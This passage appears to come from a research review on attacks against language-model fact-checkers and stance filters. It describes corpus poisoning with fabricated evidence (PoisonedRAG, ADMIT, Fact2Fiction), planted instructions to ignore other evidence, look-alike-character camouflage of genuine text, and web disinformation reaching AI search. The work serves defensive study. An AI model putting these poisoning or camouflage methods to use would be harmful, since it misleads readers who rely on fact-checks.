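Generating several candidates and using a classifier to pick one that clearly supports the claim can make an unreliable generator dependable. If one candidate in four clearly supports the claim, a single attempt succeeds 25% of the time, but ten independent attempts produce at least one success about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

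The table shows KGAT's accuracy and the percentage of planted sentences that its retriever selected. In every case, the genuine evidence was still available.

| Planted evidence | Refuted claims correct | "Not enough information" claims correct | Planted sentences retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 72.4 | – |
| Rewritten | 51.2 | – | 95.2 |
| Rewritten, with stance-guided selection | 38.4 | – | 94.4 |
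| Newly generated | 61.2 | 60.5 | 70.1 |
| Newly generated, with stance-guided selection | 42.0 | 32.2 | 85.7 |

Selection added 12.8 points to the damage from rewritten evidence, even though the retriever returned slightly fewer of the sentences. The extra damage must therefore come from the sentences' effect on the verifier. For newly generated evidence, selection added 19.2 points on refuted claims, but part of this increase probably came from retrieval, because sentences that clearly support a claim also tend to match its topic.

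Abdelnabi and Fritz also tried a version of the rewriting attack that used the retriever to choose which words to replace and which final sentences to use. These sentences were easier to find than those chosen by stance, and KGAT's retriever selected 99.1% of them. But they were less persuasive, with accuracy on refuted claims at 43.7%, compared with 38.4% for stance-guided selection.

In Du and colleagues' study, generated articles reduced KGAT's accuracy to 42.4% on refuted claims and 15.5% on "not enough information" claims. That attack used ten articles per claim, some of which repeated the claim. Abdelnabi and Fritz excluded exact copies, and when they added one rewritten sentence per claim, accuracy on refuted claims was still only about 44%.

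A stance filter would be poorly suited to stopping this attack, because the attacker has already selected sentences with a high probability of support. Abdelnabi and Fritz did not put a filter in front of KGAT, so the share of planted sentences that would pass is unknown.

### Why the attacker can use a different classifier

An attacker using stance-guided selection does not need the defender's classifier. The attacker keeps sentences that actually support the claim, which any good classifier should label as supporting, rather than exploiting a flaw in a particular model. Two classifiers are most likely to differ on unclear passages, which the attacker discards.

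In the experiments, the attacker's classifier was a BERT model that read the claim with one sentence at a time, whereas KGAT reads five sentences together. Abdelnabi and Fritz then tested the same planted sentences on three other verifiers without adapting them. The rewritten evidence had similar effects on all three:

| Verifier | Refuted claims correct, no attack | Refuted claims correct, rewritten evidence |
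|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | 72.8% | 36.9% |
| KGAT with RoBERTa | 74.7% | 44.9% |
| CorefRoBERTa | 77.5% | 42.1% |

By contrast, a camouflaging attack that relies on how BERT splits text into tokens lost much of its strength against the RoBERTa models.

The attacker also needed little training data. With a tenth of FEVER's training set, the attack that generates new sentences became stronger, and the others were almost as strong as before. That attack cut KGAT's accuracy over both kinds of claim to 25.1%, compared with about 37% when the attacker used all the data. Abdelnabi and Fritz found that a generator trained on fewer examples wrote simpler sentences, which were less like Wikipedia's but supported the claim more directly.

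Du and colleagues had worried that a real attacker would not know a claim's exact wording. Abdelnabi and Fritz tested this by rewording the claims after creating the planted evidence. With rewritten evidence, accuracy on refuted claims was 40.5% for the original wording and 39.1% for the new wording. With newly generated evidence, it was 44.1% and 41.3%. Rephrasing a claim before checking it would therefore not have protected against either attack.

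All these models were related to BERT and trained on FEVER, so the attacker and defender differed only modestly in these tests. Later work found the same pattern across a wider range of models, where text refined against one language model also misled ten others.

### True claims were harder to attack

Both teams could easily make false claims look supported but struggled to make true claims look refuted. A generator can write support for a false claim from the claim itself, but refuting a true claim first requires a counterclaim, a statement that cannot be true if the original claim is.

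Du and colleagues first generated counterclaims automatically by replacing an important word in a claim and keeping the versions that an NLI model scored as most contradictory. For the claim that Bessie Smith was a singer, this produced "Bessie Smith was a vegetarian", which does not contradict it. After they added articles based on such counterclaims to the corpus, KGAT's accuracy on true claims rose from 86.2% to 87.5%.

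Writing 100 counterclaims by hand did not strengthen the attack, and accuracy rose from 92% to 93%. Given the title "Bessie Smith cannot sing", Grover wrote about a Bessie Smith who was due to perform at a football game. Du and colleagues suggest that Grover handled negation poorly and had also learned facts about the people named in the claims during training. Some FEVER claims, such as "Girl is an album", are hard to contradict.

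Abdelnabi and Fritz had somewhat more success with 150 true claims and handwritten counterclaims. Accuracy fell as they added more sentences, but the effect was limited. Negated counterclaims were again a problem because they often led to text that agreed with the original claim. Some counterclaims were also compatible with the original. For example, Jack Falahee can be both a singer and an actor.

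In other cases, the generated text did contradict the claim, but the verdict stayed the same. For example, KGAT was given the true claim that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*. Of the five evidence sentences it received, three were planted sentences stating that Columbia Pictures had released the film, and one was a genuine sentence naming Fox. KGAT still classified the claim as "supported", and the probability fell only from 0.96 to 0.86.

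### Do verifiers look for any agreement?

Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that verifiers may look for any evidence that agrees with the claim and give little weight to evidence against it. This would explain the asymmetry. A single planted sentence could lead a verifier to label a false claim as supported despite genuine evidence against it, and a true claim could keep its label despite several planted sentences if one genuine sentence supported it.

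Some of their other results fit this explanation. Accuracy on refuted claims was 49.2% when rewritten sentences replaced the genuine evidence and 51.2% when they were added to it, so keeping the genuine evidence helped with only about two claims in a hundred. CorefBERT's sharp drop in performance when articles contained the claim itself also fits.

"Any agreement" is too strong, because these verifiers may lean towards support but opposing evidence still affects their verdicts. KGAT still rejected 38.4% of false claims under the most effective rewriting attack, even though its retriever selected nearly all the planted sentences. In Du and colleagues' test, MLA rejected 71.84% when about half of its evidence was planted.

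A further experiment suggests that the poor quality of the planted text also limited the attack on true claims. Abdelnabi and Fritz removed the genuine evidence for the 150 true claims, and KGAT's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 42.0%, mostly because it switched to "not enough information". They then added the sentences meant to refute the claims, and accuracy rose to 52.6%. If genuine evidence had been the only protection, these sentences should have lowered accuracy.

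By a rough calculation from the reported figures, the planted sentences raised the share of claims that flipped to "refuted" from about 7% to 24%, so some of the text worked as intended. But the share judged "supported" also rose, by 10.6 points, probably because much of the planted text agreed with the claim by mistake. For example, one sentence meant to show that *In the End* had poor reviews said it received "generally positive reviews".

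The balance of FEVER's training data may be another reason the verifiers lean towards "supported". The data contains about 80,000 supported claims, 29,000 refuted ones and 35,000 without enough information, which may bias uncertain predictions towards "supported". Abdelnabi and Fritz also note that the verifiers had not trained on contradictory evidence. The verifiers' prior knowledge may also favour true claims. Du and colleagues found that CorefBERT got 27.09% of refuted claims right even when all the evidence was planted, compared with 15.26% of "not enough information" claims. They infer that the model had learned something about which claims are true before it saw any evidence.

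Retrieval may add to the imbalance, since word matching tends to favour passages that agree with the claim. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) states that most systems for checking claims against open collections look only for supporting evidence, and proposes also searching for the claim's negation.

The logic of the task does not explain the asymmetry, since if anything it favours refutation. The annotation rules for *FEVEROUS* (2021), a dataset similar to FEVER that also uses tables, require evidence for every part of a claim to label it supported, but evidence against only one part to label it refuted. An attacker who wants to discredit a detailed true claim therefore needs to contradict only one detail.

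Later results suggest that the asymmetry depended heavily on the models of the time. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, used GPT-4o to write planted text against equal numbers of true and false claims, with newer language models as verifiers. With five planted passages per claim and ten passages retrieved, the attack reversed 75% of verdicts on average. Even if it reversed every verdict on a false claim, it must also have reversed at least half of those on true claims:

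$$2 \times 0.75 - 1 = 0.50$$

The 75% combines both directions, so some asymmetry could remain. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports a combined rate. *ADMIT* differs from the early studies in both the generator and the verifiers, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered more. Better writing probably accounts for some of the difference. Qazi and colleagues observe that text made by adding "not" or negating a verb often fails to displace genuine evidence and lacks its tone, whereas newer models can invent specific denials, like those in the Amazon example.

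A defence designed around the early pattern could therefore leave true claims exposed to planted refutations. *CoVer* (2026) describes a system that runs an extra check on the evidence before accepting a "supported" verdict, but not before returning a "refuted" one. Planted refutations would have to pass one fewer check than planted support.

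## Fabricated evidence against fact-checkers built on large language models

The verifiers in the 2022 and 2023 tests were small models trained on FEVER, and some accepted almost any sentence that agreed with the claim. A large language model interprets text more accurately and encodes more knowledge, so it might detect when a planted passage conflicts with the other evidence or with what it learned in training.

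Most of the newer tests use *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an attack on question answering, as their baseline. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds texts that match the question and give that answer. The attack worked without inside knowledge of the system. With five planted texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) succeeded 61% to 91% of the time with only one planted document per question, though it was tested on collections of fewer than 10,000 genuine passages.

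These figures may overstate the danger to fact-checkers. Wu and colleagues point out that such attacks often assume that planted text dominates what the model reads, whereas a fact-checker usually finds credible evidence as well.

### A few planted passages beside genuine evidence

Wu and colleagues designed ADMIT for this harder setting. The attacker knows the claim and can search the web, but knows nothing about the defender's corpus, retriever or verifier. The attacker can add a few short passages but cannot change or remove genuine ones. The added passages are ordinary prose with no hidden instructions.

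Since the attacker cannot test a passage on the real system, ADMIT tests it on a stand-in language model. ADMIT gathers genuine evidence for the correct verdict, shows it to the model together with a draft passage, and revises the draft until the model returns the wrong verdict. The earlier stance-guided selection of Abdelnabi and Fritz did not include this opposing evidence, because its classifier checked only whether a sentence supported the claim when read alone.

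Only 26% to 46% of first drafts changed the stand-in's verdict. When the team removed the rehearsal, the attack's success on FEVER claims fell by about 32 points against o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, although the retriever still found nearly all the passages.

The main test used 100 claims each from FEVER, SciFact, Climate-FEVER and HealthVer. Half the claims were true and half false, and GPT-4o had judged all of them correctly from genuine evidence. Each verifier then read ten passages, of which at most five were planted. The attack succeeded only if it reversed the verdict, so a verdict of "not enough information" counted as a failure. The table gives the percentage of verdicts reversed, averaged over the four datasets.

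| Verifier | ADMIT, one planted | ADMIT, three planted | ADMIT, five planted | PoisonedRAG, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 71 | 78 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 61 | 68 | 57 |
| o1-mini | 48 | 62 | 63 | 50 |

A single planted passage reversed between a third and a half of the verdicts, even with nine places left for genuine evidence. The retriever found at least 99% of the planted passages for both ADMIT and PoisonedRAG, so ADMIT's advantage comes from what its passages contain.

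The average success rate of 75% reported earlier, for five planted passages among ten, covers all 11 verifiers tested. When the verifiers read only five passages, the average was 86%, so guaranteeing that half the evidence was genuine lowered it by only 11 points. The figures for models other than GPT-4o are probably a little high, because the team did not check that each model could judge the claims correctly before the attack. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

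The attack worked best when the verifier had the least information about a claim. In a separate test on FEVER claims, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a verdict first without evidence and then with genuine evidence. Five planted passages reversed the verdict on 52% of claims where both answers had been correct, and on 75% where one had been "supported" and the other "refuted". They produced the attacker's verdict on 98% of claims where GPT-4o had answered "not enough information" both times. Du and colleagues had found the same weakness in the older verifiers.

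Some of the successful passages do not directly contradict the genuine evidence. One target was the false claim that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands. The stand-in rejected flat denials and invented legal reforms, but it accepted a passage that described Amsterdam as the constitutional capital and The Hague as the capital in practice. The verifier could treat both this passage and the encyclopedia as true and still reach the wrong verdict.

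Fabricated evidence sometimes failed to mislead better models. For the claim that the sea level at Tuvalu is not rising, three verifiers received the same planted passage about a leaked ministry report. Llama 3.3 70B treated the report as true, whereas GPT-4o and o1-mini mentioned it but based their verdicts on the genuine evidence.

Letting the model run its own searches did not protect it. Wu and colleagues built an agent that writes search queries, reads five results at a time and decides whether to search again. With five planted passages per claim, the attack succeeded 88% to 94% of the time. The agent can retrieve more evidence than a system that searches once, but all its searches used the same poisoned corpus.

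### Systems that split a claim into questions

Many recent fact-checkers break a claim into smaller questions and look for evidence on each. He and colleagues attacked two of these systems, InFact and DEFAME. InFact, which won the 2024 AVeriTeC contest, writes a list of questions and answers them in turn. DEFAME plans each search based on what it has already found.

Splitting a claim into questions makes a generic planted passage less useful. One AVeriTeC claim is that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker might plant a statement from "close friends" confirming that he wrote it. But a system that searches for where the story first appeared will find Scoopertino, a satirical site that publishes made-up Apple news, and the friends' statement is irrelevant to that question.

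Fact2Fiction, an attack by He and colleagues, therefore predicts the questions and plants evidence for each. It also exploits the explanation that a fact-checker publishes with its verdict. Before planting anything, the attacker submits the claim and reads the explanation to learn which evidence decided the verdict. Fact2Fiction then contradicts that evidence and directs most of its passages at the questions that mattered most. The attacker needs no other knowledge of the system.

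The team tested each system on 265 to 274 AVeriTeC claims that it had judged correctly. The genuine evidence, an average of 823 items per claim, stayed in place. Planting 1% of that number means adding about eight passages, and 8% means about 66. Both the attacks and the fact-checkers used GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the percentage of verdicts reversed, including results for a simple system that searches for the whole claim.

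| Attack | Amount planted | Simple system | DEFAME | InFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement of the claim or its denial | 1% | 24.2 | 17.8 | 14.6 |
| PoisonedRAG | 1% | 42.4 | 33.5 | 35.8 |
| PoisonedRAG | 8% | 57.4 | 42.4 | 45.3 |
| Fact2Fiction | 1% | 43.4 | 42.4 | 46.0 |
| Fact2Fiction | 8% | 65.7 | 63.6 | 59.9 |

Splitting the claim helped against PoisonedRAG, especially with many planted passages. It gave almost no protection against Fact2Fiction.

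The first row shows an improvement over CorefBERT, which almost always failed when Wikipedia articles contained the claim itself. Here, bare statements made up half of the evidence that DEFAME retrieved but reversed fewer than a fifth of its verdicts. The experiments differ in many ways, but repeating the claim alone seems less effective against a modern language model.

A minority of planted evidence can still mislead these systems, however. With 1% planted, Fact2Fiction's passages made up 64.8% of what DEFAME retrieved and only 25.4% of what InFact retrieved, yet InFact's verdicts flipped slightly more often than DEFAME's. One false answer to a decisive question can apparently outweigh several genuine answers to minor ones. DEFAME still gave the right verdict for about a quarter of claims when 95.1% of the evidence it retrieved was planted, possibly because its language model recognised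 some of those claims from training.

The published explanations help the attacker mainly by showing which questions to prioritize. Fact2Fiction's success rate against InFact fell from 46.0% to 33.6% when it spread its passages evenly over the questions instead of using the explanation to set priorities. It fell by only 2.6 points when the attack ignored the explanation in deciding what each passage should say. The advantage from setting priorities shrank to 3 points when the attacker could plant 8%, enough to cover every question.

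He et al. describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security. For most fact-checkers, hiding the explanations would do more harm than good. Readers would lose their main way to spot a bad verdict, and the PoisonedRAG attack, which doesn't use the explanations, still reversed 35.8% of InFact's verdicts with 1% planted evidence.

### One, two or three planted documents

In these attacks, the retriever determines how many planted passages reach the verifier. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes that variation by giving every verifier three documents per claim and replacing none, one, two or all three. Its 638 claims cover politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday life. The six possible verdicts are "uncertain" and five grades from "true" through "half true" to "false". The attacker knows the claim and its correct verdict.

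The team tested four ways of reaching a verdict, each with two language models from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4. The simplest is a single judgement by the model. SAFE checks the claim fact by fact, STEEL assesses the evidence in stages, and RAFTS generates an argument for each side before deciding. The table shows accuracy averaged over all eight combinations.

| Kind of planted document | None planted | One of three | Two of three | All three |
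|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent misleading text | 51% | 38% | 28% | 12% |
| Text in the style of PoisonedRAG | 51% | 32% | 28% | 12% |
| Genuine article with key facts changed | 51% | 28% | 21% | 9% |
| Instruction to ignore other evidence | 51% | 41% | 33% | 15% |

Accuracy is modest even without an attack because the verdict must match one of six labels exactly. With text in the style of PoisonedRAG, the first planted document lowered accuracy by 19 points, the second by another 4 and the third by another 16. A single genuine document evidently still prevented much of the loss, even when outnumbered two to one.

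Altered genuine articles caused the most damage. They keep the original's style and apparent source but change a date, a drug dose or a person's name. Planted instructions were the weakest attack on average, although they almost completely defeated some verifiers. Three documents containing instructions cut GPT-5.4's accuracy to 1.9% when it made a single judgement, while STEEL still scored 42.8%. But STEEL scored only 6.3% when all three documents were altered articles, so a verifier's resistance to planted instructions is a poor guide to its resistance to false facts.

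RAFTS is the most relevant of the four to stance filtering, since it separates the case for a claim from the case against it, much like the system of Kumar and colleagues. With GPT-5.4, one document in the style of PoisonedRAG cut the accuracy of RAFTS from 51.7% to 14.1%, and that of the single judgement from 50.2% to 37.9%.

The results differ on a second score, which gives partial credit for verdicts close to the right one. With one planted document, RAFTS scored 64.0 out of 100 and the single judgement 64.5. RAFTS probably moved towards middle verdicts such as "half true", as one might expect after reading a case for each side. With all three documents planted, RAFTS scored 48.2 and the single judgement 28.3. Even 48.2 is poor, because answering "half true" every time would earn at least 50 on any claim not labelled "uncertain". With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RAFTS kept more of its exact accuracy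 than the single judgement did after one planted document (43.4% against 39.3%), so the effect of arguing both sides depends on the model.

### Polluted comments and evidence in other languages

Some systems that detect malicious social media posts use the comments under a post as evidence. Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Risk of Evidence Pollution for Malicious Social Text Detection*, tested seven detectors on ten datasets of fake news, rumours, hate speech and sarcasm. In their threat model, the attacker changes the set of comments but not the post, and does not need access to the detector. They used Mistral-7B, a small open language model, to rewrite the comments or generate new ones.

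Comments invented by a language model lowered a detector's F1 score by up to 14.4% of its original value. Copying one genuine comment five times, which requires no language model, lowered the same detector's score by 12.2%.

Whether the invented comments supported or opposed the post also made almost no difference. That detector kept 86.6% of its original F1 score with supporting comments and 86.9% with opposing ones. If it had been responding to the comments' stance, the two kinds should have pushed it in opposite directions. More likely, the detectors had learned patterns typical of real comments and performed worse on anything unfamiliar. The study is good evidence that comments are an unsafe input, but weak evidence about a fact-checker that weighs the claims in a passage.

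Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested two small language models with 190 claims in each of four languages. The evidence was the fact-checking article about each claim, after another model had removed the sentences that gave away the verdict. Shah then corrupted the articles in four ways. The first method deleted random sentences, the second deleted those most similar to the claim, the third replaced sentences with unrelated ones, and the fourth altered important details in the sentences closest to the claim. Each method changed 40% of the sentences it targeted at the lower severity and 70% at the higher. This controlled test does not model a particular attacker, though an attacker would need to be able to edit the evidence to alter its details.

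Altering details did by far the most harm. With English evidence, Llama 3.1 8B's verdict accuracy fell from 80.0% to 22.1% with the milder edits and to 16.8% with the heavier ones. Deleting 40% of the most relevant sentences lowered it to 55.8%. The model can still reason from the rest of an article when a fact is missing, but an altered fact can push it toward the opposite verdict. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with much stronger models.

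The models were weak in some languages even with sound evidence. Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.5% in German, 24.7% in Greek and 17.9% in Romanian. Translating the claims into English raised the Greek and Romanian scores to 64.2% and 50.5%. A stance filter using such a model would probably misread many genuine Greek or Romanian passages even without an attack.

Shah counted only "refuted" as correct, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored perfectly. The figures therefore measure how readily corrupted evidence stops a model from rejecting false claims, but not how it affects verdicts on true ones. In some cases, "not enough information" may have been a reasonable verdict given the damaged article.

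### What these tests imply for stance filters

None of these experiments placed a stance classifier between the retriever and the verifier to discard passages. In *PoisonedRAG*, the language model only looks for an answer. The main verifiers in the ADMIT tests read all the passages together, and InFact and DEFAME combine findings on separate questions. Each leaves the language model to weigh the two sides. RAFTS makes the sides explicit, but it writes arguments instead of filtering documents. The clearest use of stance labels is in the ADMIT attack, which labels search results by stance to find the genuine evidence that its passages must overcome.

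One variation in the ADMIT study comes close to a stance filter. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each of the ten passages separately and took a majority vote. With five planted passages, this method raised the attack's success rate by an average of 21.3 percentage points, from about 68% to 89%.

They suggest that a genuine passage often settles only part of a claim, so GPT-4o abstains, answering "not enough information", when it reads that passage alone. A planted passage is written to settle the whole claim, so it still produces a vote when GPT-4o judges each passage separately.

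A stance filter also judges passages one at a time, and it would discard the genuine passages labelled "neither". The verifier could then not combine them, as it must for claims like FEVER's about the Rodney King riots. This is the best available evidence that filtering would raise the share of planted passages with real passages and a capable model, as it did in the earlier worked example.

The comparison is inexact because a vote gives every passage equal weight, whereas a verifier behind a stance filter still assesses the surviving passages together and may discount some of them. A strict filter might also discard subtle planted text. For example, the passage about The Hague acknowledges that Amsterdam is the constitutional capital, so a classifier could reasonably label it neutral. Filtering would then push the attacker back towards flat denials, which the stand-in verifier had rejected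 for that claim. A fairly simple experiment could test whether this benefit outweighs the loss of genuine evidence.

### Planted pages in AI search

In laboratory experiments, researchers plant text directly in the corpus, whereas on the web someone has to publish a page that a search tool then finds and uses.

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), of the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The test used 15 false narratives, according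 to the AI Incident Database. Sadeghi and Blachez also counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and argued that they were meant for AI models more than for people.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a much lower rate. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots from two countries, with repeats, collecting 416 answers. Only 5% repeated a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones and failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation.

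They also dispute that deliberate manipulation explains the citations of Pravda sites. Nearly all 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered. They attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and argue that deliberate manipulation would have shown up across all kinds of questions.

That last step is doubtful, because an attacker who planted stories on neglected subjects would produce exactly this pattern, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that planting works best on such subjects. Whatever the network's intentions, a fact-checker that retrieves the page faces the same problem. The audit does give good reason to think that volume alone has little effect on well-covered subjects. But it used only 13 questions, and NewsGuard chose its 15 differently, so neither percentage measures how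 often ordinary users meet planted claims.

*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a more direct test from October 2026. Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, while posts on other topics mostly failed. An invented concept is a complete data void because no genuine page exists to contradict it.

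Other recent cases involve people with something to promote:

- ChatGPT cited at least one site from a network posing as local news in 19 answers about contested elections to the US House of Representatives, about half of those that the broadcaster NPR tested. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) relays the finding. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. NPR could not establish who ran the network. The trouble here is hidden authorship and one-sidedness, since the stories need not be false.
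- A fake think tank reportedly published hundreds of pseudo-academic texts so that chatbots would use them as sources, according to Ferri (2026), in *Un finto think tank per influenzare l’intelligenza artificiale*.
- Perplexity showed risky shopping sites in 15% of its answers about 151 brands, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%, in a study by the company Podqi. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, adds that smaller brands fared worst. Many such sites probably target shoppers in general, with chatbots as one more route to them.

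Landymore also describes a BBC journalist who easily got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot dog eater. As with the invented concept, there was probably little genuine text on the subject to compete with the false claim.

These cases show that planted pages can reach a language model through ordinary web search, as the laboratory studies assume. None of them involved a dedicated fact-checker with a stance filter.

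Manipulation of a trusted source can be harder to detect than a network of new websites. The long-running nationalist slant in the Croatian Wikipedia, for example, began before language models could produce convincing articles. A fact-checker that used that edition as its evidence corpus would have retrieved slanted passages and few that contradicted them. A rule that trusted Wikipedia for its general reputation would have made the error worse.

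## Altered text that makes a classifier mislabel or miss genuine evidence

The attacks described so far add false passages, and they could succeed even if the stance classifier labelled every passage correctly. An attacker can also try to make the classifier mislabel a genuine passage by changing it slightly. The classifier may then assign the opposite stance or label the passage neutral, although a person would still read it correctly.

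### Stress tests on stance classifiers

Schiller and colleagues measured how easily simple changes cause such mistakes. Their ten datasets cover news, social media, debating forums, web search results and an encyclopedia, and range from 2,394 to 75,385 examples. They compared BERT models trained on one dataset each with a joint model, which started from general language tasks and then trained on all ten datasets. They altered every test example in three ways:

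- For the paraphrase test, they used machine translation to turn each text into German and back.
- For the negation test, they put the tautology "false is not true" before each sentence, which leaves the stance unchanged.
- For the spelling test, they swapped two letters in one word of each text and mistyped a letter in another.

The table shows macro-F1 averaged over the ten datasets.

| Test | One dataset per model | Joint model |
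|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.618 | 0.670 |
| Paraphrase | 0.601 | 0.638 |
| Negation | 0.591 | 0.587 |
| Spelling | 0.557 | 0.577 |

One comment on extending the school day reads "So much easier for parents!" Misspelling "easier" as "esaier" and "parents" as "oarents", along with two more errors in the claim, changed the label from support to opposition. BERT has no entry for "oarents", so it splits the word into "o", "are" and "nts", which carry little information about parents.

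The tautology probably works because classifiers learn to treat "not" as a sign of opposition, a shortcut described earlier. It lowered performance more on the dataset closest to fact-checking, which pairs rumours with evidence sentences from the website Snopes. On that dataset, macro-F1 fell from 0.753 to 0.590 for the joint model and from 0.727 to 0.594 for the model trained on Snopes alone.

Some of the altered texts no longer meant the same thing. In a sample that Schiller and colleagues checked, only 63% of the paraphrases kept their meaning, so a changed label was sometimes reasonable. Their robustness score therefore gives less weight to unreliable tests. It amounts to

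$$R(s) = 1 - \frac{\sum_a c_a\,[f(s,t) - f(s,a)]}{\sum_a c_a}$$

where $f(s,t)$ is model $s$'s macro-F1 on the unaltered test and $f(s,a)$ its macro-F1 after alteration $a$. The weight $c_a$ is the share of altered examples judged acceptable, which was 0.63 for paraphrases, 0.58 for spelling errors and 1 for the tautology. The models trained on one dataset scored 0.967 and the joint model 0.929, which correspond to average losses of 3.3 and 7.1 points.

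Training on more datasets thus made the classifier more accurate but less robust. Schiller and colleagues suspect that the joint model had overfitted to biases in its larger training set, since its robustness rose to 0.970 when they trained it on only 10% of the data. A more accurate model also has more points to lose, but this does not explain the whole difference. With 30% of the data, the joint model's macro-F1 was 0.632, close to the 0.618 of the fully trained single-dataset models, yet it lost 5.2 points while they lost 3.3.

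These tests apply the same kind of change to every text, regardless of how the classifier responds. An attacker can instead look for the change that works best on a particular passage.

### Hiding genuine evidence

Abdelnabi and Fritz's camouflaging attacks took this more targeted approach on FEVER. As in their planting experiments, the attacker had no access to the verifier. For several of the attacks, the attacker trained a separate classifier, nearly the same as a stance classifier, on pairs of a claim and one evidence sentence. A program then searched for small edits that made this classifier less likely to give the right label.

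Some edits replaced words with synonyms or other words that fit the sentence. Others replaced letters with characters that look the same but have different computer codes, so the model receives unknown or misleading fragments instead of familiar words.

Another method, which needed no classifier, used a standard paraphrasing model to write several versions of an evidence sentence. The attacker then kept the one that the retriever ranked lowest for the claim. That version often left out the fact needed to settle the claim. It can be fluent and entirely true, so checking its accuracy would not expose the attack.

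The table shows the effect on KGAT when the attacker altered up to five sentences per claim. All figures are percentages, and the last column covers only verdicts that changed.

| Change to the evidence | Supported claims correct | Refuted claims correct | Altered sentences retrieved | Changed to "not enough information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 71.2 | – | – |
| Synonyms | 68.9 | 65.4 | 42.1 | 73.6 |
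| Words that fit the context | 50.7 | 59.7 | 30.3 | 69.3 |
| Paraphrase that omits the key fact | 51.0 | 54.3 | 54.4 | 83.8 |
| Look-alike characters, chosen using the classifier | 39.6 | 50.3 | 55.2 | 83.6 |
| Look-alike characters, chosen using the retriever | 62.3 | 60.5 | 31.5 | 88.9 |

Most of the changed verdicts became "not enough information", as expected when evidence seems to disappear, either because the retriever no longer finds a sentence or because the verifier can no longer interpret it. The two rows for look-alike characters suggest that the second problem caused much of the drop in accuracy. Edits chosen using the retriever hid more sentences, but those chosen using the classifier caused more wrong verdicts. Abdelnabi and Fritz think the classifier was better at identifying the words that mattered, whereas the retriever sometimes gave weight to words like "is". When they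 allowed more edits per sentence, the retriever-based attack became the stronger of the two and cut accuracy on supported claims to 25.9%.

Camouflaging needs no counterclaim, so it also worked on true claims, where the early planting attacks had limited success. Altering a single sentence with look-alike characters lowered accuracy on supported and refuted claims from about 80% to 53.7%, and altering up to five sentences lowered it to 45.0%. One altered sentence can be enough to cause a wrong verdict because many FEVER claims depend on very little evidence.

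Rewording claims before checking them offered little protection. Against the look-alike attack, rewording raised accuracy on supported claims from 41.1% to 44.8% but lowered it on refuted claims from 51.6% to 46.6%.

A model can also make the opposite error and still treat a passage as sufficient evidence after part of it has been removed. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* describes a 2022 experiment in which models had the most trouble noticing missing adverbial phrases and the least trouble noticing missing dates.

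### Why the original has to disappear

In all these camouflaging results, the altered sentence replaced the original. When Abdelnabi and Fritz kept the original and added the altered sentence, the attacks almost entirely failed. Accuracy on supported claims was 88.3% with look-alike characters and 88.8% with the paraphrases, compared with 89.0% without an attack.

A camouflaged sentence adds nothing to the case against a claim. If the original is still available, the retriever can find it and the verifier can read it as before. The altered copy is at worst one more neutral sentence among the five, and a stance filter would help by discarding any added copies it labels neutral. But a planted sentence pushes the verdict in a particular direction, so it can work while the genuine evidence remains.

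Camouflaging therefore requires control over the genuine text, which an attacker is unlikely to have at every source that reports a fact. For this reason, Abdelnabi and Fritz recommend drawing evidence from diverse, independent sources. They also caution that the failure of added copies may not extend to other attacks. A future attack might add passages that rank above the original and push it out of the top five.

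### What a stance filter loses

If a stance classifier wrongly labels a genuine passage as neutral, the filter discards it before the verifier or a human reader sees it. Without the filter, a more capable verifier might still have understood a sentence with a few strange characters, and a person checking the evidence would have seen nothing wrong with it.

Discarding a passage also makes the classifier's mistake hard to notice. An opposing passage mislabeled as supporting stays in the evidence, where a reader can spot the contradiction, but a discarded passage leaves no trace unless the system records what it removed. Without that record, a verdict of "not enough information" looks the same whether nobody has written about the claim or the filter has removed the relevant evidence.

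Camouflaging could also reduce the number of passages an attacker has to plant. In the earlier example, the two genuine opposing passages outweighed a single planted one by 1.60 to 0.95. If the attacker alters the stronger opposing passage so that the classifier labels it neutral, the filter removes it, and support outweighs opposition by 0.95 to 0.70. The attacker then needs one planted passage and one edit instead of two planted passages.

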